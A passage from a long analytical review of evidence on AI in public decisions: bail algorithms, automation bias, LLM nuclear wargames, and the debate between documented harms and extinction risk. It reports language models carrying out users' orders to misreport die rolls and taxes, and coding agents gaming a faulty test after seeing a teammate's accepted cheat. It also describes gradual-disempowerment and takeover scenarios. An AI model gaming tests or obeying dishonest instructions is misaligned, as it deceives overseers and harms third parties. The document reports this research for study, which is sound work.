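A study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were more likely to detain people accused of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. A rule that makes all judges follow the score, or lets all of them ignore it, will therefore be wrong for some of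 them. A court would have to measure the results of each judge's overrides to know which judges should be allowed to overrule the score.

### Cheating through a machine

People also behave differently when they give instructions to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with the die-roll task, a standard measure of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each one, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

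In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three ways to have a simple program do it.

| Method | What the person did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Said which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
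| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had similar results. The researchers' explanation is that a rule such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6" makes people spell out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the method to the machine.

The drop from 95% to 15% may exaggerate the effect of vague goals. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the real rolls, so vague goals do seem to encourage cheating.

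Later experiments used ordinary written instructions, which 390 people wrote for both a human helper and a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, at similar rates for humans and machines. Human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40% of orders to cheat fully in the die-roll task and a similar one about tax, although they earned more by obeying. The language models carried out about 95% of such orders in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. About 14% of the instructions to machines in the die-roll task asked for full cheating. At that rate, 1,000 delegated tasks would yield about 134 fully dishonest reports from machines and 35 to 56 from people.

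The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. General reminders about honesty did little to stop three of the four from misreporting die rolls. A flat ban on doing so, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but a company would have to write such a ban for every task.

Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* provides a counterexample to the finding in *Nature*. Players had to contribute money to avert a shared loss, and groups cooperated more when each player committed in advance to a program that played for them, perhaps because nobody could then back out mid-game.

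### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Companies increasingly let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 such agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, along with instructions not to write code around the test and to report the problem if it could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

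When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the jump from 7% to 94% came from the team instructions, which also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone raised cheating among lone agents to 44%. In a comparison that changed only the record, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

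An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code in the record also cheated. That code passed a test that honest solutions always failed, so these agents may have copied a method rather than followed a norm. Warnings from an honest teammate worked far better before the cheat was accepted than after.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, but new agents given only their notes cheated barely more often than usual. All the tasks involved code, most of the agents ran on one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. How often one cheat would lead to a chain of others in a real company is unknown.

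### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Radiologists are highly trained, but they still miss many errors in AI output. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

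This conflicts with the Swedish trial less than it seems to, because software that is right often enough can improve a hospital's results even if its radiologists accept many of the mistakes. But when radiologists accept many mistakes, their check adds less protection than the hospital may assume, and a sudden fall in the software's accuracy could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

Reviewers also miss problems that the software fails to flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the important events, while those with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when it gave no alert, even though their instruments showed everything they needed.

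The experiments closest to military decisions use volunteers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), people sorted briefly shown images into enemies and civilians and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their choice, and their accuracy fell substantially.

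In a larger test, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it.

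But people in a study of reoffending forecasts changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on scores. Automation bias therefore depends heavily on the setting. Holbrook's volunteers saw an image briefly and could not look at it again, while a judge can read the case file and hear from the defendant and the lawyers on each side.

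### Why the tool helped in one place and not another

No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so any explanation for the different results is partly guesswork. But the Swedish trial had several advantages that most of the systems in the benefits offices and targeting centres lacked.

The trial's researchers could learn whether a decision was right, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually. The task was also narrower than "maximize profit", which requires a machine to choose the means, because the software looked for one disease in one kind of image. And the trial used the software to pick out the riskier scans for closer attention, and these still got two readers, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency laid off most of its fraud investigators.

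Feedback also seems to matter. In experiments where volunteers learned after each guess whether it was right, they predicted reoffending almost as well as a commercial algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that volunteers did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. Bail judges rarely get this feedback, and they never get it about people who stay in jail.

These conditions don't guarantee success. The bail score had a narrow task and a measured outcome, but it achieved nothing. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with a weather forecast, which is useful because an umbrella is known to keep off the rain. A cancer diagnosis likewise leads to a treatment that often works. But if bail barely affects behaviour, a judge could do nothing useful with even a perfect prediction.

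The forecast also has to work outside its developer's own tests. Raji and colleagues cite a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well according to its developer's figures, but outsiders found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged many without it, so staff came to distrust its alarms.

### From the laboratory to agencies and armies

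The bail studies are the best evidence about real officials, but judges are unusual because they are hard to remove from office and used to disagreeing with people. A caseworker with 200 fraud flags a day, or an insurer's coordinator with a target for following the algorithm, has much less freedom to overrule software. The bail studies therefore offer little reassurance about a benefits office. Michigan's fraud findings are a better guide to what review achieves there, although they did not come from an experiment. They were often wrong even when an official took part.

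The die-roll experiments are further from real life. Participants could gain 25 cents and had no boss, victim or reputation to think about. An official who falsifies a report risks their career, which should make cheating rarer, but may also have far more to gain. The appeal of a vague order is the part most likely to carry over, though nobody has yet tested this in an agency. A manager can ask a system to "maximise savings" without saying that honest claimants should lose money.

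The gap is wider still for armies, because no military has published a trial of its targeting software. Trained officers should recognise targets better than volunteers do. But some Israeli officers reportedly approved targets in Gaza within seconds, with little feedback on whom the strikes killed, and reviewers in the laboratory did badly under those conditions. The effect is probably in the same direction for armies, but its size could be quite different.

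Agencies and armies could measure how often their staff catch errors without putting anyone at risk. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a benefits agency could add invented claimants with known errors to its queue of fraud flags. An army could put a school with an outdated database entry on a practice target list and count how many officers notice the error.

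## How documented harms differ from speculative risks

Researchers can run trials of existing AI systems, such as software that reads mammograms. Trials can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the case for worrying about much more capable AI rests on theory, trends and simulations. People have argued for years about how much attention these risks deserve alongside documented harms.

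### Acemoglu and Alexander

In *The AI we should fear is already here*, an article for *The Washington Post*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) argued that AI was already displacing workers, helping China watch the Uyghurs, influencing bail decisions and damaging public debate. He advised dealing with these harms and said to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

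The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He compared the article to saying that because climate change is causing wildfires now, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. He also pointed out that Acemoglu's own study had found no effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. The article's main example of a present harm was therefore uncertain.

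Alexander is right that evidence of AI harming people today doesn't count against the possibility of it destroying them later. But he was slightly unfair to say that Acemoglu's article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. Acemoglu wrote that nearly all progress had been on narrow tasks and that AI was nowhere near true reasoning. Those claims have aged worse than the rest of the article, but if true, they would have been a reason to expect superintelligence to be far off.

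Alexander also argued that most complaints about present AI apply equally to electricity, which powers barbed-wire fences and propaganda too. He thought superintelligence would be different because it would be a new kind of actor, not just a tool for people who mean harm. But the distinction between actor and tool is less clear when people delegate decisions to present AI. Michigan's software, for example, decided whom to accuse of fraud without any official looking at the case.

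Acemoglu's essay *Harms of AI*, released two months after the article, was more cautious. It covered lost privacy, weaker competition, excessive automation and damage to democracy. Acemoglu conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial, but argued that they were still worth understanding before they became hard or impossible to reverse. People who worry about superintelligence give much the same reason for acting early.

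By August 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu had changed his position on what AI can do. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that he thinks "you have to really have your head in the sand" to call AI a stochastic parrot (a machine that strings together plausible words without understanding them). He praised AI's mathematical proofs but still wanted developers to redirect AI towards helping workers. The worst outcome he described, in which more than half of people have no job and liberal democracy collapses, is also a speculative risk.

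### Six points of comparison

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false welfare debts, makes a useful comparison with the fear that advanced AI will escape human control.

| | Robodebt | AI that escapes human control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Court rulings, a royal commission, payment records | Theory, trends, experiments on current models |
| Victims | 526,000 people, each with a recorded debt | Nobody yet, possibly everyone |
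| Probability | Certain, because it happened | Expert guesses that differ enormously |
| Scale | More than A$1.2 billion in refunds and compensation | Up to the whole human population |
| Reversibility | The money can be repaid, but the dead cannot be brought back | None, if people die out or lose power for good |
| Who can act | One government, by ending the scheme | Several companies and governments, before any of them sees the harm |

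Documented harms and speculative risks are hard to compare by expected deaths, which are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For speculative risks, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If that outcome killed all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 400 million, far more than all the deaths in the cases on record. If the true probability is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000.

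Where to spend money depends on how much harm a given effort prevents, so even a reliable figure for the expected harm wouldn't settle the question. A cheap check would have exposed Robodebt's error, but nobody has shown how much any measure reduces the risk of extinction.

Governments can learn from Robodebt and do better next time, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive. Demanding a documented case before acting on such a risk therefore amounts to deciding not to act. This is the best argument for spending something on speculative risks, though it doesn't establish how much to spend, and it applies to every imaginable way the world could end.

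Documented harms and speculative risks overlap, because saying whether a past harm will recur also requires a forecast. One example is whether Britain's child benefit checks will again cut off families who never left the country. That forecast is much better than any about superintelligence because it concerns the same agency, the same kind of data and a known mistake.

### Forecasts that came true and forecasts that failed

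Autonomous killing was a speculative risk until recently. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that weapons that choose their own targets were feasible "within years, not decades" and would be cheap to mass-produce. By July 2026 a Russian drone apparently built to choose its own targets, with a computer costing a few hundred dollars, had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

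Evidence about weapons that can choose their own targets has come in stages. Engineers first showed that such a weapon could work, then armies reportedly used it, and then people died in an attack by one, although its software may not have chosen the target. A risk can therefore be partly documented, and armies may buy the weapon in bulk while critics wait for complete proof.

Other forecasts have failed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, now one of the best-known people warning about extinction, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every scan. Counting only the warnings that came true would be misleading. The drone forecast also required a much smaller leap from existing technology than superintelligence does.

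Sceptics have made poor forecasts as well. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) called current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and argued that the fear of superintelligence distracts from the power of a few companies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the hypothesis without seizing any resources. The proof shows that "narrow" is now out of date as a description of the models, but it is weak evidence that a far more capable system with more freedom to act would be safe.

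El Louadi also wrote that no AI system had ever kept improving itself without human direction. That claim has held up better, although AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. El Louadi supported it partly by noting that yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. This was always weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%.

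El Louadi's table of "observable" and "speculative" risks similarly lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as observable, although the figure is an estimate of what AI might do to jobs, not a count of jobs lost. Forecasts like this are often used as evidence of present harms, which makes those harms look better documented than they are.

### Nuclear wargames with language models

Experiments in which language models play war games fall between documented harms and speculative risks. The models are real and other researchers can repeat the tests, but nobody gets hurt, and no government is known to have let a model make the kind of decision these games simulate.

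Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. This is how often each model reached four levels of escalation:

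| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or put forces on alert in 95% of games, a figure that is easy to misread as the share in which they launched weapons. The last column also needs care. It represents three cases, and a model deliberately chose all-out war in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had picked a less extreme option, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. (Those options were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, so it was hardly being peaceful.)

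No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In crises where nuclear escalation was possible, the models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers. Most of these were threats, and the model that most often chose to use a nuclear weapon did so in only 1.9% of its answers.

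These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using a weapon each turn would use one in about 28% of games of that length (1 − 0.98¹⁶), still well below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. The different models and the pressure of playing against a rival may explain the rest of the gap.

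The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three did so more often after the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would repeat it five times in a row only 44% of the time, so inconsistent answers need not be random. But a general who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was the usual one.

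Neither experiment included human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier American–Chinese wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. For the behavior in these experiments to cause a real war, a government would have to consult a model in a crisis, the model would have to behave as it did in the game, and leaders would have to follow its advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but that would still allow a model to write assessments for their leaders.

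### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 appeal by the editors of *Nature* to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Present harm doesn't disprove future danger, but Acemoglu's advice makes sense if attention to extinction takes attention away from benefits claimants and tenants.

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. According to this argument, such talk does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, helping companies steer debate towards the future and leading politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

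Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of this. ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the investment and the worry, and executives dominate policy discussions in many industries without predicting a global catastrophe. Attention to AI risks also isn't fixed, because people who start to worry about one may notice others. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI and organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

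Their political examples are out of date. They cite President Biden's order on AI, which dealt with bias and fraud, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also cite California's governor, who signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, but he signed a narrower bill on such risks a year later. Even when current, these examples showed only that politicians could attend to both kinds of risk, not whether present harms would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

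Hoes and Gilardi studied how news headlines affect public opinion about AI. In 2024, they recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

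Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could be due to chance. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

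This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But survey respondents can rate both risks as serious, whereas a parliament has limited time and a regulator has limited staff. Suppose the government orders a regulator with 40 inspectors to put 10 of them on catastrophic risks. Inspections of benefits software fall by a quarter, even if the public worries about it as much as before. If the government pays for 10 extra inspectors instead, inspections don't fall. A survey cannot distinguish between these cases, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

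Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies harmed lawmaking by promoting fears of extinction in 2023 to protect themselves while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The president of the European Commission repeated the warning in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech and later pushed to weaken the act. The sequence is suggestive, but lobbying over costs and competition could have produced the same result. Kayser-Bril has no document showing that companies planned it, and the strategy would have been risky because warning lawmakers about extinction could lead them to regulate AI more strictly.

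Governments ignored the false fraud accusations in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia for years before fears of extinction became a major political topic, which suggests that distraction by those fears doesn't explain neglect in general. It might still slow the response to newer cases. Testing this would require comparing budgets, inspections and parliamentary time before and after 2023, including what agencies cut to make room for work on extreme risks.

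### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk because they think present harms could grow into existential ones. Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a very capable AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

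Much depends on how fast societies repair the damage. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 6 a year to disruptions caused by AI and regains 4. After 25 years it has 50 points left, and a shock worth 60 points that it could once have survived now destroys it. If it regains all 6 points each year, it is as strong after a century as it was at the start. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.)

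Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs no collapse at all. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People steer these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need their work.
3. If AI does the work, people lose influence of both kinds.
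4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, for instance when companies grown rich from AI use their money to change the law.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence what happens.

The most original part of the argument is about the need for human work. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and content, but it has less reason to if it taxes the profits of AI companies instead. People might still be well off for a long time, which would hide their loss of power. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities.

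Robodebt partly fits this account, because removing the officials also removed a check that nobody had planned. But people pushed back, and the scheme ended.

Jedlička (2026) bases his objection on this kind of resistance in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that both theories include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and people changing their minds about a technology. He doesn't expect a calm future, though, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that competition would punish any company or country that kept humans in charge, and that growing economic power would help companies overcome political opposition. Their argument is plausible for a company with cheaper rivals, but less so for a welfare office,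 because it doesn't have competitors.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on an online forum, objects that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably acts in people's interests, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than a small group seizing power through AI or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, and it suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* replies that this objection has to explain how people would get such a trustworthy AI, because companies and governments will build it under the same pressures that the theory describes.

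*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that the theory may overestimate how well today's institutions serve people. Michigan's agency served its claimants poorly when it kept their money and ignored their calls. If influence is already that unequal, some people have less to lose than the theory assumes, and restoring the old arrangements wouldn't help them much.

The theory is also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armies might not notice a gradual loss of human control until they had already given up authority. If so, a lack of visible trouble can't count against the theory. Permanence is even harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it, and no recorded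 case comes close to that.

One useful indicator of gradual disempowerment would be workers' share of American national income, which has been about 60% for over a century and which the theory predicts will fall towards zero. Meanwhile, the theory's supporters collect warning signs. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* includes Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella started as a chatbot that helped people use government websites, and its new title doesn't show that it has any power. Albania could clarify Diella's role by publishing which decisions it makes and how often a human overturns them.
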